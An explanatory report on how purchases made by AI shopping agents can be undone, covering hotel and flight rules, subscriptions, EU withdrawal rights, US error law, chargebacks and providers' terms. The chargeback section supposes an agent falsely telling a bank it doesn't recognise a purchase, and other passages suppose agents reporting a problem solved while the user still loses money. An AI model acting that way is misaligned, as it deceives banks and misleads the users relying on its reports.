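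Many hotels charge less for the same room if the booking is non-refundable. An agent told only to find the cheapest room will tend to choose that rate. Park Jeong-in, a South Korean law professor, describes a user who asks for a fully refundable room for at most 300,000 won. The agent books a non-refundable room for 250,000 won. Park treats the guest's right to cancel with the hotel and the agent company's duty to compensate the guest as separate legal questions. Both start from the authority the user gave and the conditions the service showed before payment. Park argues that an agent should show the full price and the refund terms before it pays, and should stop if they conflict with a condition the user has called essential.

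Even a direct answer from the seller about refunds can be wrong. Park recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He had to bring a legal claim, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him 650.88 Canadian dollars. It rejected the idea that he should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. It's useful for an agent to keep a copy of the reply when it asks a seller's chatbot whether a booking is refundable.

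Concert, theatre and sports tickets are often non-refundable unless the organiser cancels the event. The buyer may be able to resell them, which can make the purchase reversible in practice. A month before a sold-out concert, the buyer might recover the full price, but they may find no one who wants a ticket to a half-empty one. Once the event is over, the ticket is worthless. Some organisers also restrict resale or put the buyer's name on the ticket, so an agent can't assume that popular tickets are safe to buy.

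### The US 24-hour rule for flights

The US regulation *Customer Service Plan* (eCFR, as of July 2026) requires airlines to let customers either cancel a reservation without penalty or hold a fare without paying for at least 24 hours after booking. The rule covers reservations made at least a week before departure, even when the ticket is otherwise non-refundable.

The airline chooses whether to offer cancellation or a hold. Nearly all choose cancellation, according to the travel site Going's *24 Hour Cancellation Policy*, but Qatar Airways and Turkish Airlines are among those that offer a hold. On those airlines, a customer who pays immediately is subject to the ordinary cancellation fees. An agent that goes straight to payment, as most people would want, gives up the hold without knowing it was available.

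The rule also doesn't apply to tickets from online travel agencies, although an agency may offer something similar, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Buying a Ticket*. If an AI agent uses a booking site to save the user $8 on the same flight, the user may lose the right to a full refund. Coverage also depends on the route. According to Going, the rule covers a Lufthansa flight from New York to Frankfurt but not a Qatar Airways flight from Qatar to London.

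Airlines don't have to make changes for free during the 24 hours, even to correct a misspelled name. The customer can cancel and book again, but the fare may have risen. If an agent misspells the surname on a $310 ticket and the same seat costs $365 by the evening, correcting the name this way costs $55. Under the US Department of Transportation's *Guidance on the 24-Hour Reservation Requirement* (2013), a customer who wants to cancel only the return half of a round trip may have to cancel both halves if the price depended on buying a round trip.

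When a customer cancels under the rule, the airline must offer a full refund in the original form of payment. It may also offer travel credit, but it may not preselect the credit or display it more prominently than the refund. An agent that clicks the wrong option could still accept credit instead of the refund. Refunds to a credit card must arrive within seven business days, and refunds of cash or cheque payments within 20.

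The rule makes a direct booking on a qualifying flight fairly safe if the user checks the agent's bookings every evening. If the user waits until the weekend to read the confirmations, the 24 hours will often have passed.

### Free trials and subscriptions

Cancelling a subscription stops future payments but often doesn't refund past ones. Suppose an agent needs one article and starts a seven-day free trial of a subscription that then costs $15 a month. The user pays nothing if they cancel on the sixth day, but if they cancel on the eighth, they avoid the second payment and may not get the first one back. An annual plan that charges $120 at the start is worse, because cancelling a week later may only stop a renewal almost a year away. Some services refund a recent charge if the customer asks, and the law sometimes requires a refund, but cancelling alone rarely triggers one.

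An agent can therefore truthfully report that it has cancelled the subscription while the user is still $120 worse off. To know what it has undone, the agent needs to find out whether the service will refund the last payment and when access ends. Even if the user cancels a mistaken trial in time, they may be unable to start another later, since many services allow only one per customer.

A subscription can also continue after the customer returns the product it came with. Best Buy tells customers who return a phone with a carrier contract that they must cancel the contract themselves and pay any fees the carrier charges. If an agent returns the phone but doesn't cancel the contract, the user keeps paying for a service they can't use. Best Buy also lists memberships among the items customers can't return.

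### Costs to sellers and other customers

A full refund can leave the buyer where they started and the seller worse off. Market Business News' *Shoppers judge returns policies before they place an order* (2026) describes a hypothetical item that sells for £100. The shop spends £10 on completing the sale. If the buyer returns the item, the shop refunds the £100 and spends another £12 on handling the return. It loses £22 even if it can resell the item at the original price.

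The loss is larger when the shop can't sell the item as new. An opened camera may have to be discounted, and a Christmas jumper returned in January may not sell for most of a year. About half of the retailers in the National Retail Federation's survey took 6 to 10 days to get returned goods back into stock. When a small company sells through Amazon and uses its warehouses, Amazon takes the refund out of the company's account and doesn't give back its fulfilment fees, so an agent's mistake can cost the seller money even if the user pays nothing.

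Late cancellations waste rooms and seats in a different way. A hotel can't sell a room for a night that has passed, whereas a shop can resell a returned camera the following week. If a guest cancels at six in the evening, the room may stay empty while someone who wanted it that morning has already booked elsewhere. The cancellation fee can make up the hotel's loss, but it doesn't help the other traveller.

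Amazon normally offers at least one free way to return an item, but it may charge for postage if the customer has "an unusually high return rate". Market Business News describes an April 2026 survey of 1,000 UK adults in which 47.6% thought it fair to charge customers who often return items.

Retailers also try to discourage "bracketing", which is buying several versions of a product intending to return most of them. Among retailers in the federation's survey that had this problem, 33% responded by charging for return postage and 36% by offering incentives to exchange goods instead of taking a refund. An agent could start bracketing without being told to, because ordering three sizes seems a sensible way to get one that fits when returns are free. Its mistaken orders might also look like bracketing in a shop's records. If a user lets an agent buy freely because each order can be returned,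 later returns may therefore cost more than the first few, including returns of things the user chose personally.

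## Legal rights to withdraw from an online purchase

Shops write their own return terms, so they can set a short deadline or refund only part of the price of an opened camera. In the European Union, consumers also have a legal right to withdraw from most online purchases, and a shop's terms can't take it away. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), known as the Consumer Rights Directive, required member states to put this right into national law. Consumers have 14 days to withdraw from a contract made at a distance, without giving a reason. A user whose agent bought the wrong thing can therefore withdraw without proving that the agent made a mistake.

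The right belongs to people who buy from a business for private purposes. A user can't withdraw if the agent ordered a printer for the user's firm or bought from a private individual on a marketplace. Marketplaces must tell buyers before they order whether the seller has declared itself a business, so an agent can check.

### When the 14 days start and how to use them

For goods, the period starts on the day they reach the buyer or someone the buyer has named, such as a friend getting a present. If several items from one order arrive separately, it starts when the last one arrives. A user who didn't know about an agent's purchase will usually find out when the parcel arrives, and will still have two weeks to withdraw.

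For a service or a download, the withdrawal period starts on the day of the contract, when the user receives at most a confirmation email. If an agent signs the user up for a language course and the user first notices the payment on a card statement three weeks later, the period has already ended. For regular deliveries, the period starts with the first one. If an agent sets up a monthly coffee order instead of a single one, the period has ended by the time the second packet arrives and the user notices the mistake.

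The buyer has to tell the seller that they are withdrawing, either on a standard form or in any other clear statement. The statement is in time if the buyer sends it before the withdrawal period ends, but the buyer may have to prove that they sent it, so an agent that withdraws by email should keep a copy. Returning the goods without a statement may not count as withdrawing. After telling the seller, the buyer has 14 days to send the goods back.

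If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the withdrawal period ends 12 months later than it otherwise would. If the seller supplies the information during those 12 months, the buyer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw.

### What the buyer gets back

Suppose a buyer orders a €120 jacket and chooses express delivery for €12 instead of standard delivery for €5, paying €132 in total. They try the jacket on, withdraw in time and spend €8 on return postage.

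| Item | Buyer pays | Buyer gets back | Buyer loses | Rule in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacket | €120 | €120 | €0 | Article 13(1): the seller refunds all payments |
| Express delivery | €12 | €5 | €7 | Article 13(2): the seller can keep the extra cost of faster delivery |
| Return postage | €8 | €0 | €8 | Article 14(1): the buyer pays to send the goods back |
| Total | €140 | €125 | €15 | |

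With standard delivery, the buyer would lose only the €8 return postage. If the shop offered only express delivery, it would have to refund all €12, because the buyer had no cheaper option. If the shop failed to say that buyers pay for return postage, it would have to pay that itself, and the buyer would lose only the extra €7 for express. An agent told to get the jacket "as soon as possible" will probably choose express, which adds €7 to the cost of returning it.

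The buyer may also owe money for damage or wear if they handle the goods more than is necessary to establish their nature, characteristics and functioning. They can try clothes on, for example, as they would in a shop. If they wear the jacket to a wedding and it loses €30 of its value, they owe the seller that €30 and lose €45 in total. They owe nothing for the wear if the seller never told them about the right to withdraw.

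This rule does not allow a flat restocking fee like the one Best Buy charges in the US for opened cameras. A seller can claim only for value that the goods lost through excessive handling, and the directive probably allows a buyer to open the box and try the camera for a few minutes.

The seller must refund the buyer within 14 days of learning of the withdrawal. It can withhold the money until the goods arrive or the buyer sends proof of posting, whichever comes first, so an agent can speed up the refund by forwarding the postal receipt. The seller must use the original means of payment unless the buyer expressly agrees to another, so it can't impose store credit. Related contracts, such as an extended warranty the seller sold with a camera, end automatically.

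### Exceptions an agent is likely to meet

Some purchases never carry a right to withdraw, including goods made to the buyer's specifications or clearly personalised. Choosing a jacket's colour and size from stock doesn't make it personalised, but engraving a ring does. If an agent orders a ring engraved with the wrong date, the user has no right to withdraw, even if they notice the mistake a minute later. Goods that deteriorate or expire quickly are also exempt, so a user whose agent orders the same fresh flowers twice has to rely on the florist's goodwill.

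The most important exception for travel is bookings for a specific date. Buyers can't withdraw from contracts for holiday accommodation, car rental, catering or leisure activities if the contract sets a date or period. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to train and plane tickets, or to package holidays, which have their own directive. Whether a user can cancel a hotel room or concert ticket therefore depends on the seller's terms. An agent that assumed the 14-day right to withdraw covered everything it booked in Europe could make expensive mistakes.

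Opening a product can also end the right to withdraw. The buyer loses it once someone unseals recordings, software, or goods that are then unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons. A shop's own rules on opened boxes cause the same problem.

The buyer of a paid download loses the right to withdraw once supply begins, if they expressly agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that this ends the right, and the seller confirmed both. If the seller skipped any of these steps, the buyer can still withdraw and owes nothing for what they received. An agent buying an e-book will often find a tick box for the agreement and acknowledgement, and tick it to get the file. Leaving it unticked keeps the right, but the seller may then make the user wait 14 days for the book.

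The rule for services is less strict. A buyer who asks for a service to start at once can still withdraw within the 14 days, unless the seller has already fully performed it, but must pay for the part already provided. If an agent buys a €120 annual plan for an online service and the user withdraws after 7 days, the user owes about €2.30 (7/365 of the price) and gets the rest back. Under the US seller's terms in the earlier example, cancelling a similar plan after a week might only stop the next renewal.

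Auctions are exempt from the right of withdrawal only if bidders can attend in person. Someone who buys from a business on an online-only auction site therefore still has the right, although an agent could easily see the word "auction" and assume otherwise.

### The withdrawal function

Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function, usually a button. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 added this duty to the Consumer Rights Directive as Article 11a. According to ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, buyers must be able to withdraw in the same place they made the contract, such as a website or app. They can still use a form or email.

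To use the withdrawal function, the buyer selects "withdraw from contract here", or an equally clear label, identifies the order, and then confirms the withdrawal in a second step. The seller must send an acknowledgement showing the date and time, which the buyer may later need as proof. Heywood explains in *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* that these requirements apply to any business that targets EU consumers, wherever it is based.

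The withdrawal button makes the right easier to use but doesn't extend it to more purchases. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* notes that the old exceptions still apply, and that a shop needs the button if it sells anything the right covers. A shop that sells both plain rings and exempt engraved ones must therefore have the button, so an agent can't conclude from seeing it that an engraved ring is returnable.

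Countries have put the duty into law at different speeds. Germany's parliament passed its act on 19 December 2025, the EU's deadline for national legislation, according to CMS's *Changes to consumer law for retailers, financiers, and insurers*. Noerr's *Implementing legislation for the withdrawal button published* (2026) says an earlier German draft nearly copied the directive and left key practical issues unresolved. In Lithuania, the consumer authority can fine sellers €500 to €5,000, according to the law firm Sorainen.

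Belgium was late, and Lexgo reported as the June date approached that Belgian companies were still waiting for a final text. K&L Gates' *New EU Withdrawal Button Requirement* (2026), a general alert from 8 July, describes the rule as in effect through local laws in all member states, but Lexgo is more specific about Belgium. Both sources are lawyers' summaries of legislation, so they don't show how many shops have added a working button. If an agent can't find a button, it should send a clear email instead of concluding that the user can't withdraw.

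### The United Kingdom and the United States

The Consumer Contracts (Information, Cancellation and Additional Charges) Regulations 2013 put the directive into UK law and stayed in force after the UK left the EU. Buyers of goods have 14 days after delivery to cancel, with much the same exceptions as the directive. The refund for the jacket would be the same amount in pounds.

If the buyer is sending goods back, a UK seller has 14 days to give a refund from when it receives them or gets proof of posting. In the EU, the 14 days start when the seller learns of the withdrawal. The UK regulations also state that the seller can deduct lost value from the refund. The EU introduced its withdrawal button requirement after Brexit, so a UK shop needs a button only if it sells to consumers in the EU.

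The United States has no general federal right to withdraw from an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers until midnight of the third business day after the sale to cancel some purchases. It covers sales of $25 or more at the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary premises, such as a hotel room or a fairground stall. It doesn't cover sales made entirely online, by post or by phone. Congress and the FTC were mainly concerned with high-pressure selling in person.

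Another FTC rule lets online buyers cancel if the seller can't ship on time, but not because they ordered the wrong item. Some states have their own rules, and airlines must follow the 24-hour rule, but a US user whose agent buys the wrong $900 camera usually has to rely on the shop's terms.

### When the buyer's agent placed the order in Europe

The 14-day right to withdraw doesn't depend on who pressed the order button. If the law treats an agent's order as the user's, the user should be able to withdraw from it like any other consumer. However, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) points out that several related rules assume a person is reading a screen.

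The seller must make sure that the consumer explicitly acknowledges the obligation to pay, and the label on any order button must make that obligation clear. Otherwise, the consumer isn't bound by the order. Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can give the acknowledgement or whether the user has to confirm separately. If a court required the user's own confirmation, users might be able to escape an agent's order without using the 14-day right, even for a hotel room. Sellers would then have a strong reason to require agents to pause for the user's approval before every purchase. Until a court decides, users can't safely rely on escaping an order this way.

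It is also unclear whether showing the information about withdrawal to an agent counts as giving it to the consumer. If it doesn't, the user might have an extra 12 months to withdraw. The user might also keep the right to withdraw if the agent ticks the box for an immediate download. Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur* raises a similar question about whether a retailer meets its disclosure duties under US law by telling the agent its terms.

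A reasonable argument for treating the agent's knowledge as the user's is that the user chose to delegate the purchase, and the seller may have no way to reach the user before the order. Busch also observes that an agent can read disclosures too long for a person to absorb and pick out the parts that matter to its user. But the user doesn't benefit from this if the agent ignores the terms it reads.

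An agent may not see the withdrawal button, because some agents exchange data directly with the shop through an application programming interface (API) instead of using its website. Busch suggests that sellers might have to provide a "withdrawal API" as well. If a seller doesn't offer one, the agent can still withdraw by email, so the user keeps the right but loses some of the convenience the button was meant to provide.

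A successful withdrawal does not settle who pays the remaining €15 for the jacket. The directive sets out what the seller and buyer owe each other, but Busch finds little specific guidance in EU consumer law on how the buyer, the seller and the agent's provider should share the risk of a wrong purchase. The buyer might have a claim against the provider under the contract for the agent or under general law, but few buyers would pursue it for €15.

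The European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for European law, has tried to fill some of these gaps. Its *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* cover the design and supply of digital assistants, the contracts they make and their suppliers' liability to third parties. The institute's fellows adopted the rules in April 2025, but they have no legal force unless lawmakers or the parties to a contract adopt them. *Digital Assistants and Consumer Law* (Twigg-Flesner, 2025) recommends them as a template for the UK. Twigg-Flesner and Busch helped lead the project, so their support isn't independent.

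Rodriguez de las Heras (2025), another leader of the project, lists principles for automated decisions, including attributing the decisions to someone and allocating the risks to the operator. The second principle would help a user whose agent made a wrong purchase only if the company behind the agent counted as the operator. A user who counted as the operator would bear the loss.

Busch also proposes that the law could require a person to confirm purchases above a certain value or in certain product categories, even when the agent otherwise acts alone. Products exempt from the right of withdrawal would be a sensible starting point for those categories, because mistaken purchases of them are harder to undo. He wants the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act to cover agents, although he expects it to amend existing consumer law rather than replace it.

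UK payment rules may already require users to confirm purchases. Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, says the UK has few fully autonomous shopping agents largely because these rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. She also reports that the UK's competition regulator holds retailers responsible for the AI agents they use, even if another company built them. That helps customers misled by a shop's agent, but it doesn't settle who pays when a customer's own agent misreads an accurate page.

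### US law on errors in automated orders

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that 49 US states have adopted, recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if nobody knew about it at the time. The Act's official comments treat an order from a person's computer as that person's own act, so a user can't cancel a mistaken order just by showing that software placed it.

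Section 10(2) lets an individual avoid the effect of some errors. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* interprets it as allowing users to avoid an agent's mistaken purchase if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) similarly argues that a user whose agent bought 100 self-heating mugs instead of one could reverse the purchase if the agent had offered no way to catch the mistake.

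The text is narrower than that. It covers an error "made by the individual in dealing with the electronic agent of another person", as enacted in Arizona State Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. For example, it applies when a user ordering mugs through a shop's own bot types 100 instead of 1, and the bot ships them without asking for confirmation. To be protected, the user must promptly tell the shop about the error, take reasonable steps to return the mugs and not have used or benefited from them. A shop can't remove this protection in its terms.

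If the user asks their own agent for one mug and it orders 100, the section probably doesn't help. The official comments limit the section to human error and treat an electronic agent's error as a system error, which other rules govern. This conflicts with any argument that the law should attribute the agent's errors to the user because it attributes the agent's acts to them. The claim would also fail if the order went through an ordinary checkout, which shows the order for confirmation before payment, because the comments treat such a screen as a sufficient opportunity to correct an error.

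Another argument is that the agent belongs to the company that runs it, so a user who gives it a wrong instruction is dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". The rest of the section counts against this. The user has to notify that other person and return the goods to them, which fits the shop much better than the company that runs the agent. The comments also refer to the electronic agent of "the other party". The section gives businesses that take orders by machine a reason to add safeguards, but a shop has no control over the safeguards in its customer's agent.

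Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that the effects of these rules are largely untested, and a court could still adopt the broader reading. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers already use confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size, partly to reduce the risk that users will cancel transactions. A confirmation prompt protects the user whether or not the broader reading is right.

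Section 10(1) covers machine errors as well as human ones, but it requires the user and the shop to have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors, and few people have such an agreement. It might require the shop to phone the user before accepting any order over $500. If the shop skips the call and accepts an agent's $2,000 order for mugs, the user may be able to avoid the order, provided they followed the procedure themselves and the call would have revealed the mistake.

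Otherwise, the user has to rely on the general law of mistake. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, sets out the test. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and have a material effect that harms the mistaken party, who must not bear the risk of it. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

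In the paper's example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for someone attending a conference in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake, but it might if the agent had left a note saying the guest was coming for the conference in Texas. By the same reasoning, a shop might question an order for 100 mugs to a small flat, but it would have no reason to question an order for one camera.

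The user must also show that they don't bear the risk of the agent's mistakes. Terms like Target's, which treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer, would make that harder. A lawsuit over a $900 camera could easily cost more than the camera, so even a user with a good argument will probably try to return it to the shop first.

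## Chargebacks and payments that cannot be recalled

A buyer who paid by card and can't get a refund from the shop can sometimes get the money back through their bank. The bank can start a *chargeback*, which takes the payment back from the shop through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard. Chargebacks are meant for cases where the shop fails to deliver, sends faulty goods or charges the wrong amount. They rarely help when an agent orders the wrong thing and the shop delivers it as ordered.

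### How a chargeback works

Suppose an agent orders a $900 camera and it never arrives. The shop doesn't answer emails, so the user opens a dispute in their bank's app. The bank asks what the user ordered and whether they have contacted the shop. It then files a claim under one of the card network's listed grounds, in this case non-delivery.

The bank may give the user a provisional credit of $900 while it investigates. The claim goes to the shop's bank, which usually takes the $900 out of the shop's account. The shop typically has a few weeks to accept the loss or send evidence, such as a courier's delivery record.

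If the shop doesn't respond, the user normally keeps the credit. If the shop sends evidence, the user's bank can drop the claim and take the $900 back, or it can challenge the evidence and reopen the case. If the two banks still disagree, the network can make a final ruling. The losing bank pays fees that can reach several hundred dollars, so the user's bank may give up on a small claim even if the user has a good case.

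A provisional credit therefore doesn't show that the user has won the dispute. An agent that checks the account after a week could see the $900, report that the problem is solved and buy another camera. The bank might take the money back a month later.

Visa and Mastercard generally allow 120 days for disputes about goods and services. The period can start when the purchase is delivered or was due, which helps people who book a concert months ahead. The bank has to file the claim by the deadline, so the user needs to complain some days earlier.

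Visa sorts the accepted grounds for a chargeback into fraud, authorisation problems, processing errors and consumer disputes. These grounds don't include choosing the wrong product. Processing errors include charging the wrong amount or charging twice for one order. Consumer disputes cover goods that don't arrive, are faulty or don't match the seller's description, as well as subscriptions that continue after cancellation and refunds a shop owes but hasn't paid.

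### Legal rights that exist alongside chargebacks

Card networks write the chargeback rules and can change them. Cardholders also have legal rights against their banks, and these rights vary by country and type of card.

| Route | Payments covered | Usual time limit | What must have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network chargeback | Credit and debit cards | 120 days | One of the network's listed grounds |
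| US billing-error rules | Credit cards | 60 days from the first statement showing the charge | An unauthorised or incorrect charge, or goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
| US electronic transfer rules | Debit cards and other electronic transfers | 60 days from the statement | An unauthorised transfer or an error in processing it |
| UK section 75 | Credit cards, for items costing more than £100 and up to £30,000 | Six years in England and Wales | The seller broke the contract or misrepresented the goods |
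| UK unauthorised-payment rules | Cards and bank transfers | 13 months | The customer didn't consent to the payment |

In the US, a credit card issuer must resolve a billing-error claim within two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days. The cardholder can withhold the disputed amount until then. For unauthorised use of the card, the cardholder can't owe more than $50. For debit cards, the bank has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 90 days for a card purchase if it gives the customer a provisional credit in the meantime.

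Section 75 of the UK's Consumer Credit Act makes the card issuer liable together with the seller. The buyer can claim against the issuer even if the seller has gone out of business, or if they paid only the deposit by credit card. This right lasts much longer than the right to a chargeback, but the buyer still needs a valid claim against the seller.

### Why an agent's mistake rarely qualifies

Suppose the camera arrives on time and works, but the agent ordered the wrong model. The user might tell the bank they never authorised the purchase. Under US law, a credit card charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* argues that this could include an agent that exceeded its instructions. For debit cards, the law presumes a payment is authorised if the user gave the agent the credentials to make it, even if the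 agent did something the user didn't intend. The user is in a stronger position if they had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission.

Kiplinger, a personal finance publication, compares the agent to a person who borrows someone's card and buys the wrong thing. The bank has no reason to treat the payment as theft, because the cardholder handed over the card.

Target's 2026 terms make the claim harder still because they treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause that makes customers responsible for reviewing their agent's activity and "promptly" reporting anything they believe is unauthorised. These terms don't bind the customer's bank or remove the customer's legal rights against it, but Target could use them as evidence in a dispute, along with proof of delivery. Target's ordinary returns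 policy still applies to the agent's purchases, so a customer with the wrong item will usually do better to return it.

The user could instead claim that the camera was not as described, but it matches the shop's description and the order. It differs only from the user's instructions to the agent, which the shop probably never saw.

According to Mondaq, there is more room for a claim under the US rule on goods that the buyer doesn't accept or that the seller doesn't deliver as agreed. The rule may help less than this suggests, because US sales law generally lets buyers reject goods that don't conform to the contract, and this camera conforms. If a claim did succeed, Mondaq expects the shop to bear the loss.

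Section 75 has the same limitation. Even if it applies, a user with the wrong camera would gain nothing from it, because the shop kept its side of the contract. Downes notes that nobody yet knows whether section 75 or chargeback protection applies to purchases made within an AI platform. One reason for doubt is that a company between the buyer and the shop can break the link that section 75 requires between the shop and the card issuer.

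Mastercard tells developers that standard chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply to purchases by agents. Users therefore keep the existing grounds for a chargeback but don't get new ones for agents' mistakes. For example, if a checkout page freezes and the agent presses the button again, it may place two orders. The rule on duplicate charges covers a shop that charges twice for one order, so it doesn't clearly cover this case.

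A chargeback can still help with other problems. If the user returns the wrong camera and the shop doesn't refund them, they can dispute the missing refund. They can also dispute the charge if the shop sends a different model from the one the agent ordered, or if a thief takes over the account and buys something.

If the user's agent placed an order, selecting "I don't recognise this purchase" in the bank's app is probably making a false claim. Banks take that claim seriously, so an agent told to get the money back might choose this option because it is the most likely to work. Merchants call it "friendly fraud" when a customer disputes a purchase that they actually made. Greenwood, in *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, warns that such claims may thrive because no definitive ruling establishes who is responsible for an agent's mistaken purchase.

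ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises users to tell the bank accurately what they authorised and what the agent did, and to keep records of their instructions, spending limits and approvals. These records could support a claim against the agent's provider even if they don't justify a chargeback. Mondaq points out that a provider that follows the card networks' rules can still face claims from its customers for breach of contract or exceeding its authority.

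### What the banks warned about in autumn 2026

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America, ING and NatWest, published principles for purchases by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) quotes their warning that liability is unclear and that disputes "do not involve all relevant parties across the value chain". In the camera example, a chargeback involves the user, the shop and their banks, but not the company whose agent made the mistake.

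The banks want procedures that include everyone involved and place liability where the error arose, according to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), a Greek account of the proposals. That would probably make the agent's provider pay for the wrong camera. The banks have a stake in this result, because they would otherwise handle many of these disputes and might bear some of the losses. Their principles are voluntary and have no timetable, so a user can't rely on them in a dispute.

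KSL, a Utah broadcaster, reported that the banks say customers may have to pay when an agent they authorised misunderstands them. The passages that PYMNTS quotes make a weaker claim, that consumers are unsure whether they are protected. The Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade body, has identified possible gaps in the laws on electronic transfers and credit cards, but it doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

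### American Express's protection for agent errors

American Express has announced a protection meant to cover the case that chargebacks do not. According to its *The next generation of commerce*, the company will protect eligible customers from charges that result from an AI agent's error. It defines an eligible error as a purchase that deviates from the "purchase intent" the customer authenticated, meaning the instructions they confirmed for that purchase.

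The protection is limited to US credit cards issued by two American Express companies. The agent must be registered with American Express, use its developer kit, and have sent it the authenticated intent. If a return is possible, the customer has to start one with the shop before claiming. American Express can then cover the full price and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused.

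Suppose the user confirms an instruction to buy a particular camera model, and the agent buys a different one for $900. The user opens the box before returning the camera, and the shop keeps a 15% restocking fee. If the agent and card are eligible, the user would have a good argument that American Express should cover the $135 fee and the return postage. It is unclear from the terms whether American Express would also cover a rise in the price of the right camera.

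American Express could refuse a claim if the user's instructions were vague, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples of subjective wording. If the user asks for the best camera under $1,000 and dislikes the agent's choice, it is hard to prove that the agent made an error.

The agent can also misunderstand the request before the user confirms it. If it prepares an instruction to buy the wrong model and the user approves it without noticing, the purchase matches the authenticated intent, so the protection may not apply.

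A missing price limit could also make a charge hard to dispute. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* describes a startup founder who told an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Under terms like American Express's, he might struggle to show that the agent had departed from his instructions, because they set no maximum price.

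When American Express set out these terms in 2026, it said it would offer the protection "in the future", although Kiplinger describes it as already available. American Express had not yet published the full terms or a list of registered agents, and the summary of the terms gave no maximum payout. Its page lists OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as supporters of the project, but that doesn't make their agents eligible. A user should check that their card and agent qualify before letting the agent buy something they couldn't return.

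### What protection Muse users have in the UK

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK on 24 November 2026. Muse can shop, book travel and send email, but it needs the user's approval before it buys anything. Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* points out that a user who approves a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't theirs. The approval would also make it difficult to claim that the payment was unauthorised.

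The user may have a claim against Meta instead, and UK users have better terms than US users. El Balad's *بوليتيكو* reports Politico's comparison of the two sets of terms. In the US, Meta limits its liability to $250, except for its own gross negligence, deliberate misconduct or fraud. It also excludes liability for an agent's mistaken or unauthorised actions as far as the law allows. A US user who loses $900 could therefore recover $250 or nothing.

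The UK terms have no financial cap and require Meta to use "reasonable skill and care" in providing Muse. Meta changed the terms after talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK regulator that enforces consumer law. UK law already applies this standard to services that businesses provide to consumers. It doesn't guarantee a refund for every wrong order, because the user would have to show that Meta had fallen short of the standard, and one mistake might not prove that. Courts have not yet tested how the standard applies to an AI agent.

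In LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*, the CMA's chief executive says the new terms are fairer but that the regulator still needs to examine how Muse works in practice. The Law Commission, which reviews the law in England and Wales, has proposed treating software as a product under product liability law, which could make AI companies strictly liable for some harms. But product liability mainly covers injury and property damage, so it might not help someone who paid for the wrong camera.

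Getting a refund may also take more work than placing the order. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) suggests that a retailer might let an agent check an order's status but assess separately whether to let it start a return or request a refund. If the retailer didn't allow returns through the agent, Muse could buy the camera but the user would have to return it.

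Banks face similar uncertainty. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, has told firms to consider carefully whether to accept payments that an agent starts, according to El Balad. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the UK's digital regulators want businesses to work out who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake and how the customer can correct it. Until businesses do, a Muse user's safest option after a wrong order is usually the shop's returns policy or the 14-day right to cancel.

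### What a successful dispute still costs

Even a user who wins a dispute may spend an hour or two collecting receipts and messages, then wait weeks or months for the final decision. If they don't get a provisional credit, they can't use the money during that time. With a credit card, they may not have to pay the disputed amount while they wait, but it can still reduce their available credit.

The merchant usually pays a dispute fee, often $15 or more, and may not get it back even if it wins. It also has to gather evidence, and a high dispute rate can lead to penalties from the card networks or higher processing costs. InfoCom reports that merchants worry about agents causing more chargebacks for reasons merchants can't control. A return is usually better for an honest shop, because the shop gets the camera back and avoids the fee.

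The merchant may also close the customer's account. This matters most in digital shops, where someone who disputes a $20 game could lose access to hundreds of dollars' worth of earlier purchases. An agent that disputes a small charge could easily cause a bigger loss than the original mistake.

A chargeback reverses a payment, but it doesn't necessarily cancel the contract. If the shop believes the customer still owes the money, it can demand payment, use a debt collector or go to court. A user who keeps the wrong camera after a chargeback is especially vulnerable to such claims. A safer approach is to cancel or return the order first and use a chargeback only if the shop refuses to pay a refund it owes.

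### Bank transfers and instant payments

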